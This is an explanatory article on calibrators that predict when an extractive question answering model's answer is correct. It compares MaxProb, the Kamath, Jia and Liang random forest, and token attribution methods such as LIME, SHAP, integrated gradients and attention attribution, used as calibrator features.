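# Explanation and attribution features for predicting when a question answering model is right

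## Predicting whether a question answering model is right

A calibrator is a small classifier that predicts whether an answer from a question answering model, called the base model, is correct. A system with a calibrator can show the answers that are likely to be right and withhold the others, which is useful when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. The general idea, selective prediction, dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections in character recognition. The simplest calibrators use little more than the probabilities the base model gives to its answers. Since about 2021, researchers have added evidence of how the base model reached an answer, such as which words the answer depended on. They developed this method on small models that copy their answers from a given text.

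### Answers as spans of a passage

In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage, and its answer must be a span, a run of consecutive words from that passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) established this format with more than 100,000 questions. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical model, which gives each token of the passage (a word or a piece of one) a probability of starting the answer and another of ending it, then outputs the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities. Suppose a passage reads "The company opened its first mill in 1867 and a second in 1871", and the question is when the second mill opened. If "1871" has a start probability of 0.7 and an end probability of 0.8, the span "1871" scores 0.56.

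Exact match and F1 measure how closely an answer matches a reference answer. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference, apart from articles and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, if the reference is "in 1871", the answer "1871" is wrong under exact match but has an F1 of 0.67.

Experiments on calibrators repeatedly use the same few datasets, mostly in the common format that Fisch and colleagues prepared. Average passage lengths in that format, which truncates passages at 800 tokens, are in brackets.

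- SQuAD: crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (137 tokens).
- TriviaQA: questions from trivia and quiz-league websites, with web pages from a search engine as passages (784).
- HotpotQA: crowdworkers' questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs (232).
- Natural Questions: real Google queries, with Wikipedia passages (153).
- NewsQA: questions about CNN articles by crowdworkers who saw only the headline and summary (599).
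- BioASQ: biomedical experts' questions about abstracts of research papers (248).
- Adversarial SQuAD: SQuAD questions with a misleading sentence at the end of each passage.

### MaxProb under domain shift

The cheapest confidence score is a number the base model has already computed. MaxProb is the probability of the chosen span:

c = max f(y | x), over all spans y of the passage

Here x is the question with its passage, and f(y | x) is the probability the base model gives to span y. The system answers only when c reaches a threshold. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually also the error rate among those answers.

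This works well while the questions resemble the training data. Under domain shift, when questions or passages come from a different source, the model becomes overconfident. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD and tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets. Exact-match accuracy fell from 81% on SQuAD to 48% on TriviaQA and 18% on SearchQA, a set of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. MaxProb also fell, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on the other datasets.

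A question answering model's confidence may be misleading on unfamiliar text because the model divides its probability among the spans of one passage. A high value means that one span stood out from the others, but a span can stand out for poor reasons, such as being the only date near a word from the question.

When SQuAD and foreign questions are mixed, a SQuAD answer with a confidence of 0.5 may well be more likely to be right than a foreign answer at 0.6, but MaxProb ranks the foreign answer higher. If the model were equally overconfident on both kinds of question, the operator could correct for it by raising the threshold.

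### The calibrator of Kamath, Jia and Liang

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues ran the base model on questions it had not been trained on, labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and trained a binary classifier to predict the label. Its probability of "correct" replaced MaxProb as the confidence score. The classifier's seven inputs were the base model's five highest answer probabilities, the length of the passage, and the length of the predicted answer. Because it uses the two lengths, it is not strictly a probability-only calibrator.

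The classifier was a random forest. A decision tree sorts examples through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the top probability exceeds 0.7 and then whether the passage is longer than 400 tokens, and predicts from the training examples that ended up in the same place. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, the software library Kamath and colleagues used, a random forest fits many such trees, each on a sub-sample of the data, and averages their outputs. According to its user guide, the input for each test is chosen from a random subset of the inputs, which makes single trees slightly worse but usually improves their average. A forest can treat a probability of 0.6 differently in a short passage and in a long one, which no threshold on MaxProb can do. Kamath and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and both did slightly worse.

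The test mixed equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one non-SQuAD dataset that neither the base model nor the calibrator had trained on. The calibrator trained on 1,600 held-out SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a different non-SQuAD dataset, which stood in for the unfamiliar questions a developer can foresee. The figures below are averages over all 20 train-test pairings of the five non-SQuAD datasets.

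| Confidence score, in the tests of Kamath and colleagues | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, base model also trained on the foreseen dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the foreseen dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Mean probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
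| Calibrator with dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ordering of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At the same accuracy, the calibrator answered about eight more questions per hundred than MaxProb. More than half of that gain required no foreign data.

Dropout switches off a random part of a network, normally only during training. For the dropout rows, Kamath and colleagues left it on at test time, ran the base model 30 times on each question with different parts switched off, and averaged the probability of the chosen answer. That average on its own slightly beat the ordinary calibrator, and the calibrator that used it did best. The method needs 30 forward passes per question and white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, while MaxProb needs one pass and only the model's output. Features that involve masking parts of the input also take many runs per question.

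Removing all five probabilities from the ordinary calibrator's inputs lowers its coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Removing only passage length lowers it to 51.7%, while removing only the top probability lowers it to 55.5%, presumably because the other four make up for much of the loss. Passage length matters partly because a long passage offers more wrong spans. A 784-token passage has more than 300,000 possible spans, and a 137-token passage has fewer than 10,000. Passage length also indicates which dataset a question came from, but telling the datasets apart is not enough to predict whether an answer is right, because the base model gets many foreign questions right. When Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of forest to detect foreign questions and withheld answers to them, coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, well below MaxProb's.

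The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb shrank to almost nothing when the test questions came entirely from SQuAD or entirely from a foreign dataset, so much of the benefit comes from making confidence scores comparable across the two kinds of question. Training on foreseen foreign data may not help outside text. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023), a study of questions about images, it made the selector worse on unfamiliar data. The grading is also noisy. Kamath and colleagues read 100 confident "errors" on TriviaQA from a calibrator trained with NewsQA, and in 62% of them the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly different span that deserved credit.

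### Ranking answers and giving accurate probabilities

The word "calibrator" can mislead, because a calibrated confidence score doesn't necessarily help decide which answers to withhold. A score is usually called calibrated when, for example, answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Deciding which answers to withhold requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish one answer from another. Scores can also rank answers perfectly while being badly calibrated, as when every right answer scores 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01.

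The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how accurate the probabilities are. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) point out in *CATfOOD* that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. The Brier score avoids grouping by taking the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), but it mixes ranking and calibration.

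Calibrating a model's scores can make its probabilities more accurate without making it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, answer TriviaQA questions without passages and then judge whether each answer was true. They then fitted a smooth, always-increasing curve to turn the model's raw score into a probability, which improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779 because such a curve cannot change the order of any two answers. When they instead trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to judge answers from the question and the candidate answer, AUROC rose to 0.852.

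Ranking is harder to improve, and it limits how much withholding answers can help. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28%.

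Accurate probabilities also matter when someone has to fix a threshold in advance. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration depends on both the score and the distribution of questions. Terven and colleagues encountered this problem on Natural Questions. Their trained judge ranked answers better than the original score did (0.787 against 0.648). But with probabilities fitted on TriviaQA, and under a rule that penalized mistakes, the system scored lower than it would have by withholding every answer.

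### Coverage-F1 AUC

The extractive experiments mostly report a ranking measure that also reflects the quality of the answers. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, sort the answers from most to least confident and plot the average F1 of the answers given so far as coverage grows. The area under this curve is the coverage-F1 AUC. For n answers it is approximately

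AUC = (1/n) × Σ (average F1 of the k most confident answers), for k = 1 to n

If four answers, from most to least confident, have F1 scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the running averages are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, and their mean, the coverage-F1 AUC, is 0.67. If both right answers come first, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and the AUC rises to 0.79. If they come last, it is 0.21. All three curves end at 0.5 because the order no longer matters at full coverage. Even a perfect ranking therefore scores below 1 unless the base model makes no mistakes, so a coverage-F1 AUC is hard to interpret without the base model's F1. Papers usually multiply the AUC by 100.

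Kamath and colleagues also report an "AUC", but theirs is the area under a plot of error rate against coverage, so lower is better. For the four answers above, this area is 0.33 for the first ordering and 0.21 for the best one. In their main test, the areas, again multiplied by 100, were 20.54 for MaxProb, 18.47 for the calibrator and 9.64 for a perfect ordering. The calibrator therefore closed about a fifth of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ordering.

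*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) reports a smaller improvement from a calibrator trained with the same kinds of input on SQuAD data alone. The error area fell from 6.71 to 6.15 on SQuAD and from 46.73 to 45.93 on average across foreign datasets. A calibrator built from a full BERT model that read the entire input did far worse than MaxProb, with error areas of 14.72 and 60.31. Varshney and colleagues suspect that correctness is hard to learn directly from text, and that a few well-chosen inputs give the classifier an easier pattern to find.

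The seven features don't capture how the model reached its answer. In the example of the two mills, the base model could produce the same five probabilities for two questions, with passages and answers of the same length. For one question, masking the word "second" makes the probability of "1871" fall sharply. For the other, masking it hardly changes the probability, and the model would have given the same date whichever mill the question named. A forest that uses only the seven features must give both answers the same score. Attribution methods, which assign each input token a share of the responsibility for an answer, can distinguish the two cases. How much does this information add to the probabilities?

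## How token attributions are computed for an answer

An attribution method explains a single number. For a question answering model, this is the probability f(x) of the answer the model chose, where x is the question and passage together. In the mill example, f(x) is 0.56. The answer stays fixed, so if the model chooses "1867" for a changed copy of the input, the method still records the probability of "1871". The method works the same way whether the chosen answer is right or wrong.

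Black-box methods only need to run the model and read off its probabilities. White-box methods need its gradients or its attention weights.

### Masking tokens and fitting a linear model

The two black-box methods that Ye and Durrett used are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and SHAP, which comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both follow the same steps for an input of n tokens:

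1. Draw a random list z of n ones and zeros, where 1 means "keep this token" and 0 means "mask it".
2. Build the copy h(z) of the input, with a placeholder token in each masked position.
3. Run the base model on the copy and record the probability f(h(z)) of the original answer.
4. Repeat many times with new lists.
5. Fit a linear model g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ to the recorded probabilities.

The coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of token i. It estimates how much the answer's probability rises when token i is present. The fit minimises

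Σ π(z) × [f(h(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

over all the sampled lists. The kernel π(z) sets how much each masked copy counts, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations short enough for people to read, so their penalty allows only a fixed number of words to have a nonzero score. A calibrator has no need for a short list, and Ye and Durrett instead use a penalty that merely discourages large coefficients.

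How a token is removed matters more in question answering than in most tasks. The standard LIME software for text deletes words instead of masking them, and it deletes every occurrence of a word at once (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If "mill" appears in both the question and the passage, both occurrences are deleted together and share one score. Masking by position gives each occurrence its own score. It also keeps the answer at the same place in the text, so the model can still give that span a probability.

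### The two weighting kernels

LIME and SHAP differ in π. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Ye and Durrett write its kernel as

π(z) = exp(−d(x, h(z)) / σ²)

where d is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a bandwidth that sets how fast the weight falls off. Ribeiro and colleagues square the distance, and so does the standard software. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for text the distance depends only on the share t of distinct words removed: d = 1 − √(1 − t). The choice of words makes no difference to the weight.

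SHAP's kernel, for a copy that keeps |z| of the n tokens, is

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|)]

where C(n, |z|) is the number of ways to choose |z| tokens out of n. The table below compares the two for a ten-token input, with LIME's default bandwidth and the squared distance.

| Tokens kept, out of 10 | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.100 |
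| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

LIME gives almost no weight to a copy with a single token left. SHAP gives that copy the same weight as one with a single token missing, and 70 times the weight of one with half its tokens left.

The infinite weights force the linear model to match the base model exactly on the fully masked input, which fixes φ₀, and on the original input, which fixes the sum of all the scores. Lundberg and Lee use these two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for these calculations, describes the cruder option of replacing infinity with a large constant such as a million.

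Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP's kernel so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values of the tokens. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee show that they are the only additive scores of this kind with all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and a token's score never falls when the model changes so that the token contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's kernel does not guarantee these properties. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) relates this result to earlier work on summarising games by weighted regression, in which different weightings lead to different known solutions.

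### A worked Shapley example

An example input has three parts: a name in the question (A), a clue in the passage (B), and a distractor (D), which is a passage sentence that resembles the clue but concerns something else. The invented probabilities below are those the model gives its chosen answer when different parts are left unmasked.

| Parts left unmasked | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
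| none | 0.10 |
| A | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and D | 0.20 |
| B and D | 0.40 |
| A, B and D | 0.70 |

The Shapley value of a part is the average amount it adds when the parts are unmasked one at a time, taken over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, and v(S) is the probability when only S is unmasked. Three parts can be added in six orders. The name A comes first in two of them and leaves the probability unchanged. When it follows B alone, it adds 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and when it follows D alone, it lowers the probability by 0.10. In the remaining two orders it comes last and adds 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Its score is the average over the six orders, (0 + 0 + 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 6 = 0.167. The same calculation gives 0.367 for B and 0.067 for D.

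The weighted regression gets the same numbers in a different way. With three parts, the six partly masked copies all have the same weight, and each part gets two estimates, one from the copy where it is the only part unmasked and one from the copy where it is the only part masked. For A these are 0 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.15. The mean is 0.35 for B and 0.05 for D. The three means add up to 0.55, but under the constraint the attributions must add up to 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the fit adds a third of the missing 0.05 to each mean, giving 0.167, 0.367 and 0.067.

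The distractor has a positive score, although removing it from the full input would raise the answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.80. The score is positive because the distractor raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 in copies with almost everything else masked. LIME gives less weight to those copies. It gives about 0.25 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.005 for D when fitted to the same eight probabilities with its default kernel and a very large number of samples. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on the link between Shapley values and local linear models, makes the general point that the choice of kernel changes how credit for nonlinear effects is divided.

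### Attribution scores partly repeat the probability

The three SHAP scores add up to 0.60, which is the answer's probability, 0.70, minus the probability with everything masked, 0.10. This holds for any input:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(fully masked input)

The fully masked input is called the baseline. If its probability is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly MaxProb. A calibrator that receives the total attribution to the question, to the passage and to the answer could add the three and nearly recover MaxProb, which it already had. LIME lacks the exact constraint, but its fitted model's output for the full input is also usually close to f(x), because copies that resemble the original get the most weight in the fit. In the example, the fitted model gives 0.70 for the full input.

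The new information is in how the attribution is split across tokens, which can differ between answers with identical probabilities, as in the mill example. A fair test of attribution features is therefore whether they improve a calibrator that already has the probabilities.

A low raw score can also mean that the model made little use of a word or that it was unsure of its answer. Suppose another answer has a probability of 0.25 with the same baseline of 0.10, and the whole difference of 0.15 comes from the name. The name's score is then 0.15, lower than the 0.167 in the worked example, where the name accounted for barely a quarter of the difference. Dividing each score by the total would separate these two cases.

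### Gradients

With white-box access, the slope of f can replace the masking. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers, and backpropagation gives the slope of the answer's probability with respect to every one of them in a single backward pass. Input times gradient multiplies each number by its slope and adds the products for each token:

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂xᵢⱼ

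where xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the embedding of token i. In a linear model without a constant term, this is exactly the token's contribution. Neural networks are not linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small example of what goes wrong. Consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

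An answer's probability also flattens as it approaches 1. Start and end probabilities come from a softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a span's start probability is p, its slope with respect to its own raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Input-times-gradient scores therefore shrink for the most confident answers, and a calibrator may treat those answers as if no word mattered. Taking the gradient of the raw score instead avoids this problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines the quantity to be explained as that raw score when a model chooses among classes.

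Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, collects slopes along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢⱼ dα

Summing over j gives the token's score. On the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. For text, the authors recommend an all-zero baseline. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural limit for them.

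In practice a computer replaces the integral with an average over m points:

IGᵢⱼ ≈ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢⱼ, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation model took 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property they call completeness. The sum of the scores therefore repeats information already in the answer's probability, as it does with SHAP.

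Two methods can give different attributions even when each method's attributions sum to the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. A similar problem arises in question answering when an answer needs both a name in the question and a clue in the passage, so the way a method divides joint credit can decide whether the name looks important.

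### Attention weights

A transformer, the type of network behind all the models here, builds up its representation of each token by drawing on the others. The attention weights set how much each one contributes. In a single attention head the matrix of weights is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ)

where Q and K are two learned transformations of the token representations and dₖ is their width. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight token i puts on token j, and each row adds up to 1. Raw attention uses these weights directly as importance scores. They cost nothing extra, since the model computes them anyway. But someone has to decide how to combine them. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, which for a 150-token input makes more than three million weights.

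Raw attention weights are a weak guide to a token's importance. *Is Attention Interpretable?*, by Serrano and Smith (2019), tested text classifiers, mostly with one or two attention layers, by setting the largest attention weight in the final layer to zero. Their main type of model made the same decision in at least 85% of cases on each of four datasets. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes an experiment on an older type of network, with question answering among the tasks. Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, and randomly reassigning the weights left the outputs essentially unchanged.

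Gradient-scaled attention multiplies each weight by the slope of the output with respect to it:

scoreᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂Aᵢⱼ

When attention weights are scaled by their gradients, a large weight counts only if changing it would change the answer's probability. Serrano and Smith tested rankings by erasing items from the top down until the classifier's decision flipped. Rankings by gradient alone or by gradient times attention often needed fewer erasures than rankings by attention alone. Sachdeva and colleagues tried raw and gradient-scaled attention as calibrator inputs, along with the two gradient methods above.

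Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. Their method scales the weights up from zero, where no token attends to any other, to their real values:

Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

Here F(αA) is the answer's probability when the network runs with its attention weights multiplied by α, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. In their example of two contradictory sentences, a separator token had large attention weights but little attribution, while the link between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest attribution.

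The result is a score for each pair of tokens, which suits question answering because the model has to match words in the question with words in the passage. In the mill example, scores for single tokens could show that "second" mattered in both the question and the passage, but only a pair score could show that the model connected the two.

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, found a flaw in scaling every layer at once. The attention in higher layers depends on what the lower layers produced, so forcing all of it to change together can distort the gradients. Their version changes one layer i at a time and lets the network compute the others as usual:

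Attr(Aᵢ) = Aᵢ ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F/ᵢ(αAᵢ)/∂Aᵢ dα

The score for a pair of tokens is the sum over all heads and layers. One example shows why the researchers used a layer-wise method. A model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, but it still answered "yes" when the researchers changed "documentary" to "romance" in one or both descriptions. Integrated gradients had given high scores to "documentary" in both descriptions, which would lead a reader to conclude that the model had compared them. The layer-wise method had instead given the credit to links with the question.

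They repeated the exercise on 50 yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, using only the scores from the original input to predict whether the model's answer would change. Predictions from LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were each correct 72% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. Hao and colleagues' method reached 66% and the layer-wise version 84%. The cut-off for each method was the one that worked best on the same 50 questions, so the methods' accuracies are somewhat too high. Even so, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, so these popular token-level scores are at best partial evidence of what the model used.

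### Where the scores go wrong

Masking produces inputs that no user would write. A question with half its words missing is often nonsense, and Ye and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what the model should do. The probability the model returns may reflect its response to strange text more than its use of a particular word. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, since the points along its path are blends of a word's vector and a zero vector and correspond to no real word. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms partly because they could not find an experiment that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method or from the effect of odd inputs.

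A mask is also only one way to make a token absent. As originally defined, SHAP averages the model's output over plausible values of the missing inputs, given the ones that remain. For text, that would mean filling each gap with words that fit the context. A fixed placeholder takes much less computation but defines a different baseline. Words in a sentence depend on one another, and Sarpong and Commey note that two common ways of filling in absent inputs agree only when the inputs are independent.

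SHAP's kernel worsens the problem with odd inputs. *shapr* describes the usual shortcut of sampling masked copies in proportion to their kernel weight. For a 150-token input, about the size of a SQuAD question with its passage, roughly 30% of the copies would keep 15 tokens or fewer, and another 30% would keep at least 135. Ye and Durrett suspect that this emphasis on nearly empty copies suits tabular data better than question answering, and they give it as the reason SHAP did slightly worse than LIME in their tests.

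Sampling also adds noise. A 150-token input has about 10⁴⁵ possible masked copies, and no method tries more than a few thousand of them. In the three-part example, if the sample leaves out the copy with only D unmasked, the regression gives A 0.20, B 0.40 and D 0.00 instead of the exact values of 0.167, 0.367 and 0.067. The scores still add up to 0.60, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

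Researchers disagree about how serious sampling noise is for LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to it because of the method's weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores stabilize with enough samples, but the number their theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. That is a worst-case bound, and far fewer samples are probably enough in practice. They also found that changing the bandwidth alone can reverse a conclusion. In one document, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

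Methods also disagree on the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5. This is less damaging for a calibrator than for a human reader, because a calibrator can learn from a biased score if the bias is consistent, and even an unfaithful score may happen to correlate with errors. Random noise is harder to learn from, particularly with only a few hundred labelled questions.

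### The cost in model runs

Ye and Durrett ran the base model on 2,048 masked copies for every question. With 150 tokens, that gives about 14 observations for each coefficient in the linear model. An average TriviaQA passage would give fewer than three if the model read it whole, and the estimates would then depend heavily on the penalty on large coefficients. Training each calibrator on 500 labelled questions took about a million runs, and every new question needs another 2,048 before the system can decide whether to show its answer. Ye and Durrett name the number of runs as the main limitation of their approach, but say it remains practical where a user pays for access to a model and not for each query.

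The white-box methods are much cheaper, as this summary shows. A gradient step is one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | Access | Computation per question | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | black-box | 2,048 runs in Ye and Durrett's setting | approximately the answer's probability minus a fitted constant |
| SHAP | black-box | 2,048 runs in Ye and Durrett's setting | the probability minus the masked baseline |
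| Input times gradient | white-box | 1 gradient step | no fixed total |
| Integrated gradients | white-box | usually 20 to 300 gradient steps | approximately the probability minus the baseline |
| Raw attention | white-box | none beyond the ordinary run | 1 for each row of each head |
| Gradient-scaled attention | white-box | 1 gradient step | no fixed total |
| Attention attribution | white-box | 20 gradient steps | approximately the probability minus its value with attention at zero |
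| Layer-wise attention attribution | white-box | 240 gradient steps, at 20 for each of 12 layers | a separate total for each layer |

Sachdeva and colleagues report that, for the same kind of experiment on a single graphics processor, computing the attention and gradient scores took one to two hours, while SHAP took three to four days. They left out LIME because it required too much computation.

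## Turning attribution scores into calibrator features

An attribution method gives one score per token, so the number of scores varies with the length of the input, but a random forest needs the same list of features for every question. Padding the raw scores to a fixed length isn't enough, because the 40th token may be a name in one passage and a comma in the next.

Ye and colleagues got around this by choosing words by hand for each hypothesis. For example, they measured the attribution on "documentary" in the question about the two films. This method only works when someone knows in advance which words should matter. Ye and Durrett used general types of token instead of hand-picked words, and a classifier learned which types matter.

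### Sums over types of token

Ye and Durrett give each token one or more properties. One is its segment (question, passage or answer). Another is its part of speech, which they take from the tagger in spaCy, a text-processing library. The tags follow the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme for English. To limit the number of features, they merge related tags, leaving 25. Singular and plural proper nouns share one tag, six verb forms share another, and words such as "which", "who", "whose" and "when" share a third. Properties can also be combined, as in "proper noun in the question".

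The feature for a property v is the sum of the attributions of all tokens that have it:

F(v, x, φ) = Σᵢ φᵢ × 1{v ∈ V(xᵢ)}

Here φᵢ is the attribution score of token i, V(xᵢ) is the set of that token's properties, and 1{…} equals 1 if property v is in the set and 0 otherwise. If a question contains two proper nouns with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, the feature "attribution to proper nouns in the question" is their sum, 0.30.

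For question answering, the properties are the three segments and every combination of a segment with a tag, so there are 3 + 3 × 25 = 78. Each property yields two inputs, one that describes the text and one that adds up attributions. Ye and Durrett compare three calibrators:

| Calibrator | Inputs | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues' features | five highest answer probabilities, passage length, answer length | 7 |
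| With input-property features | the 7 above and 78 that describe the text | 85 |
| With attributions | the 85 above and 78 attribution sums | 163 |

Most of the 78 sums are zero for any one question. A short question with a two-sentence passage might use eight tags in the question, eight in the passage and one in the answer. Together with the three segment totals, that makes 20 features that can differ from zero. A zero can mean that the text has no token with that tag, or that the tokens with that tag had no effect. The features that describe the text let the forest distinguish the two cases.

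A sum preserves a single high score that an average would dilute. If one noun in a passage of 100 nouns has a score of 0.30 and the rest have none, the sum is 0.30 and the average is 0.003. But many small scores can also add up to a large sum in a long passage. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements by large language models that answer from retrieved documents, tags the words of the model's output instead of the input. For each tag, it averages each of seven numbers that divide a token's probability among possible sources.

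Part-of-speech taggers label whole words, but language models often split a word into pieces. *TPA* gives each piece the tag of its word, so both halves of "modification" count as nouns. Summing the scores for a tag adds the halves into one score for the word, but averaging them gives a word split in two twice the weight of an unsplit word.

### The control with 85 inputs

The 85-input calibrator shows whether attributions are worth computing. Its 78 extra inputs, which Ye and Durrett describe as bag-of-word features, use the same properties as the attribution sums but no attributions. The simplest way to build them is to set every φᵢ in the formula to 1, which turns each sum into a count, such as the number of proper nouns in the question.

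Counts like these may predict errors without any knowledge of the model. A passage full of numbers gives the model many wrong dates to choose from, and a question with four names may require more steps than a question with one. Attribution sums contain some of the same information, because a sum over twenty nouns will usually be further from zero than a sum over one, and a sum over none is exactly zero. If a forest with attribution sums had been compared only with the seven-input calibrator and had beaten it, the sums might have helped only because they describe the text. The 85-input calibrator already includes the counts, so any further gain at 163 inputs has to come from the attributions.

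Extra inputs can also make a random forest worse. By default, scikit-learn's forest classifier considers a random subset of the inputs at each test, and the size of that subset is the square root of the total, rounded down. The highest answer probability is therefore a candidate in about 29% of tests when there are 7 inputs (2 of 7), but in only about 7% when there are 163 (12 of 163). Ye and Durrett list only the number and depth of trees as settings they tuned. If they kept the default subset size, adding 78 useless attribution sums would probably have made the forest slightly worse, so an improvement is unlikely to come from the larger number of inputs alone.

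The control gives weaker evidence about why attributions help, because the scores come from about 2,000 masked runs per question, and those runs contain information beyond which words mattered. With SHAP, for example, the three segment totals add up to the difference between the answer's probability on the full input and its probability on the fully masked input. A forest that has the first probability and the totals can therefore recover the second, which measures how strongly the model favoured that position in the text with every word masked. A stricter control would shuffle the scores among the tokens within each segment, which would preserve the totals but break the link between scores and particular kinds of word. Ye and Durrett's baselines don't include this test.

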